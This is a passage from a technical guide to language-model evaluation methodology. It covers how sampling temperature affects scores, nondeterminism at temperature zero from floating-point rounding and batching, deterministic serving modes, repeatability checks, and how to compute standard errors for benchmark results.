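| 0.5 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.18, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.08, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.48 |
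| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

If the model ignores the setting, about 23% of pairs will match in both batches. If it uses the setting, all or nearly all of the answers at zero will be the same animal. Ten identical answers at zero are enough to show that the setting works, because a model sampling at T = 1 would give the same animal ten times in a row only about seven times in a million.

The two temperatures need to be far apart. The match rates at 0.5 and 1 differ by only about 0.06, which is roughly one standard error with 30 answers at each temperature, so the test would often miss a real effect. Comparing temperature 0 with the default gives the clearest result.

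The prompt also has to produce varied answers at the default temperature. The question about a traveller leaving Indianapolis would be a bad choice because 97% of answers name O'Hare at T = 1. At that rate, 20 sampled answers would have a 54% chance of all being the same, and the evaluator might conclude that the model was decoding greedily.

Reasoning models are harder to test this way because small differences in arithmetic can change a long chain of reasoning, even at temperature zero. The evaluator should use the lowest reasoning effort and look for a large drop in variety, without expecting perfect agreement.

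### How scores change with temperature

For models that accept a temperature, the usual reference used to be *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) by Renze and Guven. They gave nine models multiple-choice questions from established benchmarks and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and because Song and colleagues found that temperature tends to matter much less on multiple-choice questions than on programming problems.

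The effect of temperature depends at least as much on the model as on the task. In Pinhanez and colleagues' experiment, a higher temperature hurt a small Llama model but not a large one. Grover used an arithmetic experiment to test whether a model's design could explain such differences, comparing sparse models, which use only part of their network for each token, with a dense model, which uses all of it. The sparse Mixtral-8x7B was about as stable as the dense Qwen2.5-3B across four settings from greedy decoding to T = 1, but OLMoE-7B, another sparse model, became less accurate as the temperature rose.

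Grover concludes that training a model to follow instructions does more for its stability than the choice between sparse and dense designs, since Mixtral and Qwen had this training and OLMoE did not. This is plausible because such training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, so temperature has less effect. But the conclusion rests on only three models, and they did not include a dense model without instruction training to compare with OLMoE.

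Raising the temperature can lower scores much more when the output has to be exactly right. One test of Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, measured round-trip accuracy, or how often something comes back unchanged after the model converts it into another form and back again. Phi-4 scored 35.7% at temperature 0 and 13.9% at temperature 1, a drop of more than half.

Small risks add up in tasks like this. Suppose an output is 200 tokens long, and at each step the right token has probability 0.995 and a single wrong one has 0.005. At T = 1, the whole output is correct only about 37% of the time (0.995^200). At T = 0.5, the chance of a wrong token falls to about 0.000025 per step, and the output is correct 99.5% of the time. At zero, it is always correct. A multiple-choice answer with no written reasoning involves only one draw, so the same model would score only half a percentage point lower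 at T = 1 than at zero.

Lowering the temperature helps only when the right token is the most likely one, which may be why Phi-4 still failed on almost two thirds of the items at temperature zero.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to temperature, even when they write long programs. In a test of three Gemini 3 models on 3DCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the stronger models' scores stayed about the same from T = 0 to T = 1. The Flash-class models, Google's faster and cheaper ones, wrote more reasoning tokens at T = 0. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to save money on repeated runs could lose part of the saving to these extra tokens.

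Most models that no longer accept a temperature setting are strong, so losing it probably changes their accuracy scores less than Phi-4's results suggest. The loss does more harm to debugging and regression testing.

### Why reasoning models get stuck at low temperatures

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The guide gives no measurements, but the looping has a good explanation.

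If a passage has appeared twice in the text so far, a model is more likely to produce it a third time, because repeated text in the training data often keeps repeating. With sampling, each step has some chance of drawing a token that ends the repetition. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so once that token continues the repetition, the model usually keeps repeating until it reaches the length limit.

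Suppose a model keeps rechecking the same line of algebra. At T = 1, it has a 5% chance of moving on after each check and a 95% chance of checking again, so about 8% of sampled replies would still be stuck after 50 checks. At T = 0.5, the chance of moving on falls to about 0.3%, and 87% would still be stuck. At T = 0, all of them would be. Setting a low temperature instead of zero may therefore not prevent such loops.

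Reasoning models are especially prone to repetitive loops because they often go back over earlier steps, and each return is a chance for a loop to start. The extra reasoning tokens that Gemini's Flash-class models wrote at temperature zero may reflect milder looping, but they could also come from longer reasoning without repetition.

Loops lower scores because a reply that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer. They also make testing more expensive. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $12 per million output tokens for shorter prompts, so a reply that runs to the model's limit of 65,536 tokens costs about 79 cents, compared with about one cent for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Evaluators who test at temperature zero should report how many replies hit the limit. If 6% did, and the greedy score is 5 points below the sampled one, loops could account for the whole difference.

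### Settings that developers recommend

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained network so that anyone can run it. Users can choose any temperature, but developers usually recommend one. LM Studio, a program for running these models on a personal computer, lists a temperature of 1, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64 for Google's Gemma 4, the same values as the fixed defaults of Gemini 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek recommends lower temperatures for its older R1 model, so no single temperature suits every reasoning model.

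The top-p value can change scores substantially. At 0.95, the decoder keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.95. In the 200-token example, this removes the wrong token at every step, so the output is always correct at T = 1, compared with 37% of the time when the model samples from the whole vocabulary. Sampling still affects the output at steps where the most likely token has a probability below 0.95.

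Studies that sampled at T = 1 without top-p, including Song and colleagues' comparison, probably overstate how much accuracy a user would lose by sampling with Gemma 4's recommended settings. Repeating the HumanEval comparison with those settings would be useful because it showed the largest gap.

A developer's default temperature is a reasonable choice for an evaluation because many programs that use the model will leave it unchanged. The developer may use a different temperature in its own chat product.

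### Choosing a setting, step by step

1. Look up the rules for the exact model, then send one request at temperature zero. If it returns an error, leave the setting out. If it succeeds, run the test with the one-word prompt before relying on it.

2. Use the settings of the program that people will use, if there is one. Otherwise, use the developer's defaults for temperature, top-p and top-k, and state the reasoning effort explicitly in every request.

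3. If the model accepts a temperature, try two or three values on a small set of questions that won't count towards the final score. Fifty questions with ten answers each is enough to reveal a drop as large as Phi-4's. If the scores are close, use the default and say so. If they aren't, the final report should include results at more than one temperature.

4. If the model has no temperature setting, do the same with reasoning effort. At 2,000 output tokens per answer, 500 answers come to a million tokens for each effort level tested. That costs $40 on Claude Fable 5.2 and $20 on Claude Opus 5.5, plus a smaller amount for the prompts. Each answer may need its own request, since Gemini models from the third generation on don't support asking for several answers at once.

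5. Fix the settings before running the full test, and don't choose the temperature that scores best on it. Suppose a model's success probability is 0.7 on all 400 items at each of five temperatures. Random variation alone would make the best of the five runs score about 72.7% on average. A developer who reported that run would gain 2.7 points over a competitor who ran the test once.

6. When only some of the models in a comparison accept temperature zero, sample from all of them at their recommended settings and compare their average success probabilities. Testing Gemma 4 with greedy decoding and GPT-6 Astra with sampling would compare two different quantities. Greedy scores for the models that allow it can go in a separate column, which helps readers compare them with older results. Turning off reasoning in GPT-6 Luna so that its temperature matches Gemma's would make the comparison less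 fair, unless users will also run it without reasoning.

7. Publish the settings that the requests contained and the settings that took effect. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, an accurate entry would be "temperature not adjustable, provider default 1.0", with the reasoning effort, the length limit, the model name and the dates of the run. Another researcher can then tell whether a different score might come from a different model or from changed settings.

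## Checking whether temperature zero gives the same answer twice

Some models still accept temperature zero, which removes the random draw, but the same request can still return different text when repeated. The model's token scores differ slightly each time, which occasionally changes which token is most likely. Evaluators can measure how often this happens and can largely prevent it on servers they control.

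### How rounding can change an answer

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the top line, 0.1 is so small compared with 1e20 that it is lost to rounding before the subtraction. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

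A language model computes its scores with billions of multiplications and additions, usually on numbers stored in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how busy the server is, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles many requests together in a batch. When the batch is small, the software may split long sums into parts to keep the whole chip busy, then combine the partial totals. A large batch already keeps the chip busy, so each sum can stay in one piece. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores in batches of different sizes.

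The difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two greedy runs on one question produce the same text up to a certain word. In one run, the probability of the next word was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the two sentences ended up different.

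Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and it rarely gets back to the old one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server that batched them. The two replies to a request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs stopped matching almost completely. Long answers are harder to repeat than short ones because they contain more places where two tokens might be nearly tied.

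### Why the other requests matter

Some GPU programs add up the results of parallel threads in whatever order the threads finish, but the programs that generate text almost never do. Engineers often use that varying order as a simpler explanation for why answers differ at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab rejected the explanation in September 2025, quoting a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of the mistake. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The result for a single row did change when the company multiplied it in a batch of 2,048 rows instead of on its own.

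By this account, a server would give the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again. An API user controls only one of those requests, so from the user's side the output varies unpredictably.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The lab got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match at most about 8% of the time. All the replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a marking script that checked the birthplace could have given all 1,000 replies the same mark.

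The company then rewrote the relevant GPU programs, known as kernels, to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, got a similar result on a different task. The model, Gemma 4 31B, read documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a given requirement. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times each from eight programs at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs matched those from a server handling one request at a time. With batch invariance off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic assessment system, but only that one setting changed between the two runs, so the result supports the batch explanation.

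### What serving software offers in late 2026

vLLM and SGLang, the two best-known open-source programs for serving models, both have a deterministic mode that the operator can switch on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes tests of SGLang's mode with Qwen3-8B. One of the prompts produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but every prompt produced only one output in deterministic mode.

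The main drawback is speed:

| Test | Cost of deterministic mode |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab: vLLM, 1,000 short replies | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before it improved one of the kernels) |
| LMSYS: SGLang, 256 requests at a time | 34% longer on average, leaving out the slowest option |
| Gond and colleagues: SGLang, 11 requests at once | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Suzuki: vLLM, eight programs sending requests | 18% longer |

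These tests used different models and workloads, so they do not show which program is faster. For an evaluation of a few thousand questions, even doubling the running time is usually acceptable. A company with millions of users would need much more hardware to handle the same traffic, which is probably one reason hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero.

In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but the deterministic mode slowed down all of them. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size, and returns to the last matching token when a check fails. More than half of requests never failed a check. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding batches to a fixed shape instead, so that ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order.

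Switching on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical results for every model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta and lists the models it has been tested on. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by comparing each model's scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the software divided the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode also passed with one version of its attention code, but with another version it failed nearly all comparisons of one type. On Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every type.

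A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, and Gemma 4 gave identical outputs when Suzuki ran it, even though it isn't on vLLM's list. An evaluator who needs exact repeats should still test their chosen model under a realistic load.

### How much hosted models vary at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral-8x7B. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each at temperature zero, with top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's best run scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than its worst.

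The paper also reports a much larger gap. Mixtral scored 75% on college mathematics when a question counted as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and 3% when all ten had to be right. No single run had either score. Mixtral answered most of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, but these differences partly cancelled out in each run's total.

Atil and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. One is the share of questions on which all ten runs gave the same final answer, and the other is the share on which all ten gave exactly the same text. GPT-4o's results, with a few worked examples in the prompt, show how different these can be:

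| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Putting three objects in order | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Choosing a funny edit of a film or band name | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For most evaluations, getting the same answer from repeated runs matters more than getting the same text. The text also needs to match when another program has to parse the reply or when someone will audit the reply as a record.

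Requiring ten runs to agree is a strict test. If each run had a 93% chance of giving a question's usual answer, all ten would agree on only about 48% of questions. The 50% figure for college mathematics is therefore compatible with a fairly small chance that any one rerun changes the answer.

Atil and colleagues couldn't inspect the hosted services, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without any speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. This fits the batch explanation but doesn't rule out other optimisations as a cause.

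Their models are now old, and newer hosted models are harder to test because few accept a temperature of zero. Suzuki sent the 70 medical-device prompts to seven commercial models in October 2026, reaching each through two services. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero. Through Anthropic's own API, its text varied on 31 of the 70 prompts over five runs, and its verdict varied on 4. Through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, its text varied on 2 prompts and its verdict on none. The model version and settings were the same on both services, so the description "Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero" doesn't fully identify what someone tested.

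Total scores on large tests can be quite stable even when individual answers change between runs. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system built on GPT-4o-mini, all at temperature zero, on the same 1,540 questions. The totals ranged from 77.9% to 78.7%. Variation of this size matters little when comparing two systems that are 5 points apart on a test that large. But stable totals don't show whether the model will approve a particular document tomorrow.

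### Running the same model on different hardware

Outside researchers who want to reproduce a score usually have different machines. Yuan and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS 2025) tested how much this matters by running four open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. They also compared BF16 with FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant decimal digits.

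The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and the two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
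| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest effect as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the gap between the highest and lowest scores. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 scores means that gap was at least 17.5 points. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the gap was at least six questions, or 20 points. The same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point on the 500 questions of MATH-500, so much of the effect on AIME is due to the test's short length.

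Reasoning models' replies vary more across set-ups because the models write so much before answering. For both DeepSeek models, the length of a reply to the same AIME question had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across set-ups, compared with about 200 or less for the other two models. This variation makes it harder to show that a new method shortens a model's reasoning.

Using FP32 throughout removes most of the variation but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of questions produced different texts on different set-ups, compared with over 90% of MATH-500 questions with plain BF16.

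LayerCast makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't keep the order of additions constant, so the model can still occasionally choose a different token when two are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes kernels that add in the same order on every GPU. In seven test calculations, these kernels gave results identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia GPU, whereas LayerCast's results never matched on all three. The new kernels cover the large matrix multiplications but not every part of the model.

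Batch invariance alone doesn't guarantee the same results on different hardware. When Suzuki moved the deterministic system to another type of GPU, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts. A second machine with that type of GPU reproduced all of the first machine's results 11 days later.

Changing the software can have an even larger effect. Verma cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's score on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs with the same weights, prompts, number format and hardware. Some of that variation came from default settings that a user could have corrected, and the rest came from rounding.

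### Three meanings of "deterministic"

When researchers call an evaluation deterministic, they may mean any of three things:

| Meaning | How to check it | What it is useful for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same set-up gives the same output again | Repeat the requests under different loads | Debugging and regression testing |
| Another set-up gives the same output | Change the GPU, batch size or serving software | Letting other researchers reproduce the result |
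| The score represents the model | Compare it with scores from many sampled answers | Predicting how often users will get a correct answer |

Qin and colleagues give a formal definition that covers only repeatability on a fixed set-up. It requires that two requests to the same model in the same configuration, with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator, produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both replies reach. They point out that a system could meet this definition and still compute the wrong scores.

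A score can be identical on every machine and still be unrepresentative. Model C in the 400-item example is right 45% of the time when sampled, but with batch-invariant kernels and FP32, everyone who tested it with greedy decoding would get zero. A deterministic server would also reproduce the useless score from Verma's 8-token limit.

One reasoning model's AIME scores varied by at least 20 points across 12 set-ups because small rounding differences led it to different chains of reasoning. With FP32, it got the same score on all 12. That score is easier to reproduce, but it still rests on one chain of reasoning per question, and many of those chains passed through near-ties between tokens that could have gone the other way. Greater precision settles which token is narrowly ahead without making that token a better guide to how the model usually answers.

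A score can be representative even if the text isn't repeatable. Yuan and colleagues also sampled from the same model at T = 0.7 and averaged its AIME accuracy over 64 runs. Across six set-ups, the average had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points, even though the replies varied freely. This took 64 runs instead of one greedy run, but it measured what a user could expect and gave a more stable score.

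### A repeatability check for API users

An evaluator with only API access can't control the batch, but 200 requests are enough to show how much the batch affects the results of a particular test.

1. Confirm that the temperature setting has an effect, using the one-word prompt. A pair of matching answers to a test question is not enough. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes sending one question twice to DeepSeek R1, which accepts a temperature of zero but ignores it. Both final answers were correct and identical, while the working was different.

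2. Pick 100 questions at random from the test and send each one twice at temperature zero. The two requests should be identical, with the same precautions against saved replies as in the one-word test.

3. Leave at least a day between the two rounds, and run them at different times of day so that the server's load varies. Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting, gave the same verdict in all five runs on any one day but changed one or two verdicts the next day. A check that finished in an hour would have missed this.

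4. Compare the full texts, the final answers and the marks separately. The share of questions that get the same mark both times is the test-retest agreement.

5. Estimate how far the total score could move. If a share d of the marks differ between rounds, with changes equally likely in either direction, the difference between two full runs on N questions has a standard deviation of about √(d/N). With d = 0.05, that is 1.1 points on a 400-question test and 4.1 points on a 30-question one.

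Sending many questions twice is a better use of requests than sending a few questions many times. If all 100 pairs match, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the questions in the full test would change between two runs. Suzuki calculates that after five identical replies to a single question, the chance that any one run changes the answer could still be as high as 45%.

If repeated greedy runs give different texts but the same marks, greedy scores are repeatable enough for comparing prompts. If the marks often differ, a single greedy run is a noisy measurement, and the evaluator should average over several runs, as with sampling.

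### What to log

Besides the settings and the model name, the log for a hosted model should contain the complete request, the raw reply, the exact time, and the service that handled the request. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show why the service matters. Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server's configuration. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, the company has changed something, but a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the batches were the same.

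On their own servers, evaluators should also record:

- the exact version of the weights and the number format
- the type and number of GPUs
- the version of the serving software and its attention code
- the batch limits and any deterministic mode

Verma changed only the attention code within one serving program, and the output changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. The limit on how much prompt text the server processes at once can also matter. When Suzuki lowered it from 16,600 tokens to 4,096 and ran eight requests together, more than 110 of 776 outputs changed, even with batch invariance switched on.

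The log should include the prompt as the model received it. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. In tests that ran past midnight, the date change caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs, which looked like differences between GPUs. Using a fixed date in the template solved the problem.

### What a seed fixes

A seed makes the random draws repeat, but the sampled token also depends on the probabilities, which rounding can still shift. Suppose "yes" covers the interval from 0 to 0.600 in one run and from 0 to 0.599 in the next. A draw of 0.5995 selects "yes" the first time and "no" the second, even though the seed is the same. If rounding moved a boundary by 0.001 at every step, a 1,000-token reply would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere. Real shifts are often smaller, because at most steps one token is almost certain.

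Setting a seed does not guarantee that a hosted model will repeat its answer. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports four pairs of identical requests to a hosted model at T = 1, with the same seed within each pair, and no pair produced matching replies. On a server that the researchers controlled, all 34 repeated requests produced matching replies. Four pairs is a tiny sample, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed, since its replies contained no fingerprint or other sign that it had used the seed.

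Seeds work much better with batch-invariant kernels, which keep the probabilities the same from run to run. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 by default, and the same seed always produces the same response, even at temperatures above zero. An evaluator can collect ten different answers to a question by sending it with ten different seeds, and later reproduce each answer exactly. Anyone testing an open model this way can sample at the recommended temperature and still get repeatable results, which were the main reason for using temperature zero.

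## Choosing how many answers to sample and stating the error

An evaluator who samples must decide how many answers to collect for each item, and readers need to know how far off the resulting score could be. This is usually measured by the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of that value.

### Where the error comes from

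Suppose an evaluator picks N items at random from a large pool of similar ones and collects K answers to each. The score could be off because the items happened to be easy, or because the model happened to draw good answers. We can calculate the two effects together:

1. A single answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that mark (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p).
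2. Averaging K independent answers divides this variance by K.
3. Items also differ in p. Write Var(p) for the variance of p across the pool, and E[p(1 − p)] for the average of p(1 − p). By a rule called the law of total variance, the two parts add, so one item's average mark has variance Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K.
4. The score averages N independently chosen items, which divides the variance by N:

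variance of the score = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Var(p) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and E[p(1 − p)] measures how much its marks vary across repeated answers to the same item. Sampling more answers per item shrinks only the E[p(1 − p)] part, while adding more items shrinks both.

Model A in the 400-item example has a success probability of 0.9 on half the items, 0.6 on a quarter and 0.4 on a quarter, with an average of 0.7:

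Var(p) = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.045

E[p(1 − p)] = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.165

| Answers per item | Calculation | Standard error (points) | Value it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | √((0.045 + 0.165) / 400) | 2.3 | 70% |
| 5 | √((0.045 + 0.033) / 400) | 1.4 | 70% |
| 10 | √((0.045 + 0.0165) / 400) | 1.2 | 70% |
| No limit | √(0.045 / 400) | 1.1 | 70% |
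| 1, greedy | √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) | 2.2 | 75% |

In practice, an evaluator doesn't know p but can estimate the standard error from the marks. They average the marks for each item, take the standard deviation of the 400 averages, and divide by √400, which accounts for both parts of the formula. A common mistake is to treat five answers to each of 400 items as 2,000 independent results, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points instead of 1.4. With 50 answers per item, the same mistake gives 0.3 points instead of 1.1.

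Sometimes only the 400 items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. In that case Var(p) drops out, and model A's standard error is 2.0 points with one answer per item and 0.9 with five. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of items, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators should state which one a published error describes.

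Repeated answers can reduce the error much more on one test than on another with the same average score. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, reading small tables and judging logical arguments. Scores varied less across repeated answers to the same question in the table task, but its questions differed more in difficulty. Sampling more answers per question would therefore reduce the error more in the logic task.

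### Miller's argument against lowering the temperature

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make a score less noisy. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour. It can also turn variation between answers to the same item, which an evaluator could average away by sampling more answers, into variation between items, which remains however many answers they sample. Even when it does reduce variation, it can do so by moving the score away from the value the evaluator wanted to know.

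In Miller's first example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at T = 1 on a true-or-false test. Repeated sampling can lower the variance of an item's average only to Var(p), which is 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds each p to 0 or 1, which triples Var(p) to 1/4. In another example, p is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Greedy decoding raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and makes Var(p) about five times as large.

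Model A behaves much the same way. Greedy decoding raises its Var(p) from 0.045 to 0.1875 and its score from 70% to 75%. With one answer per item, the greedy score has a slightly smaller standard error than the sampled score (2.2 points against 2.3). With two, the sampled score's standard error falls to 1.8 points, while the greedy score's stays at 2.2 because repeating a greedy answer adds no information. The bias is worst for Model B, which has a success probability of 0.7 on every item. Greedy decoding gives it a score that is 30 points too high, with a standard error of zero.

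Temperature has little effect on the total error of a single run because each mark is either 0 or 1. If the expected score is m, the variance of one mark is m(1 − m), regardless of how much comes from the choice of questions and how much from randomness in the answers. Wang found this pattern when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from randomness in the answers at T = 0.8 and from the choice of questions at T = 0.2, but the total was about the same.

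Miller's argument does not apply if the product runs at temperature zero, as Miller acknowledges. The argument is also weaker for regression tests on a fixed set of items, where Var(p) is irrelevant and a greedy run has almost no error apart from the small variation that remains at temperature zero.

When the answer is a single token and the API returns log-probabilities, Miller recommends reading p directly from them. For model A, this would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points with one request per item.

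### Intervals from repeated runs

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend the opposite of Miller, a temperature of zero with a fixed seed. They gave six models two tests about compass directions, one with 100 questions and one with 5,760, and ran most of them up to 30 times. From n runs with average score x̄ and standard deviation s, they calculated a prediction interval:

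x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

Here n′ is the number of runs in a future repeat of the experiment, which they set equal to n. The value of t comes from a standard statistical table (2.78 for a 95% interval from five runs). They suggest adding runs until the interval is less than about one percentage point wide. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, this rarely took more than three runs, but Model A, sampled at T = 1, would need about 130.

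The interval covers only the variation in the average if someone repeated the experiment on the same questions, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 84% on the 100-question test. If those questions are a sample of the many that could test the same skill, the 95% interval is about ±7 points, even if every run gives the same score.

Blackwell and colleagues' results also include an example of the bias Miller warns about. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger test from 55% to 59%. Their advice works well for reproducing a score, but an evaluator who wants to know how a product performs at its default settings should follow Miller. Blackwell and colleagues make an exception for such tests.

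### How much scores vary between runs

Total scores on large tests are fairly steady with sampling too. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B at T = 1 answered few of the MMLU-Redux questions consistently (at least nine times out of ten), but its ten accuracy scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

Consistency also helps show which answers to trust. At T = 1, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B was consistent on half the questions and got 86% of those right, compared with 62% of all questions.

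Scores on small tests vary much more. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of every test.

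Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, sampling alone can't give runs on the same N items a standard deviation above √(0.25/N). The table compares this limit with measured values:

| Test | Items | Limit from sampling (points) | Measured standard deviation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 30 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| AMC'23, same model | 40 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| AA-LCR-Ar, Jais 3 models | 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 on average |
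| SWE-bench Verified, T = 0 | 500 | 2.2 | More than 1.5 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 500 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe standard deviations of "5 to 15 percentage points", but sampling can't produce a standard deviation of 15 points on 30 items. That figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

Differences of this size can easily be mistaken for progress. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points on SWE-bench Verified may be noise. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models and found no significant improvement over the model the developers had started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests.

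Some variation remains even with more answers. *TGRL* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, averaged 16 answers per problem, but its scores on tests of 30 or 40 problems still had standard deviations of roughly 1 to 4 points across five repeats. On 30 problems, sampling alone should produce a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points. The higher values may be due to chance, since five repeats give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, or something else may have changed between runs.

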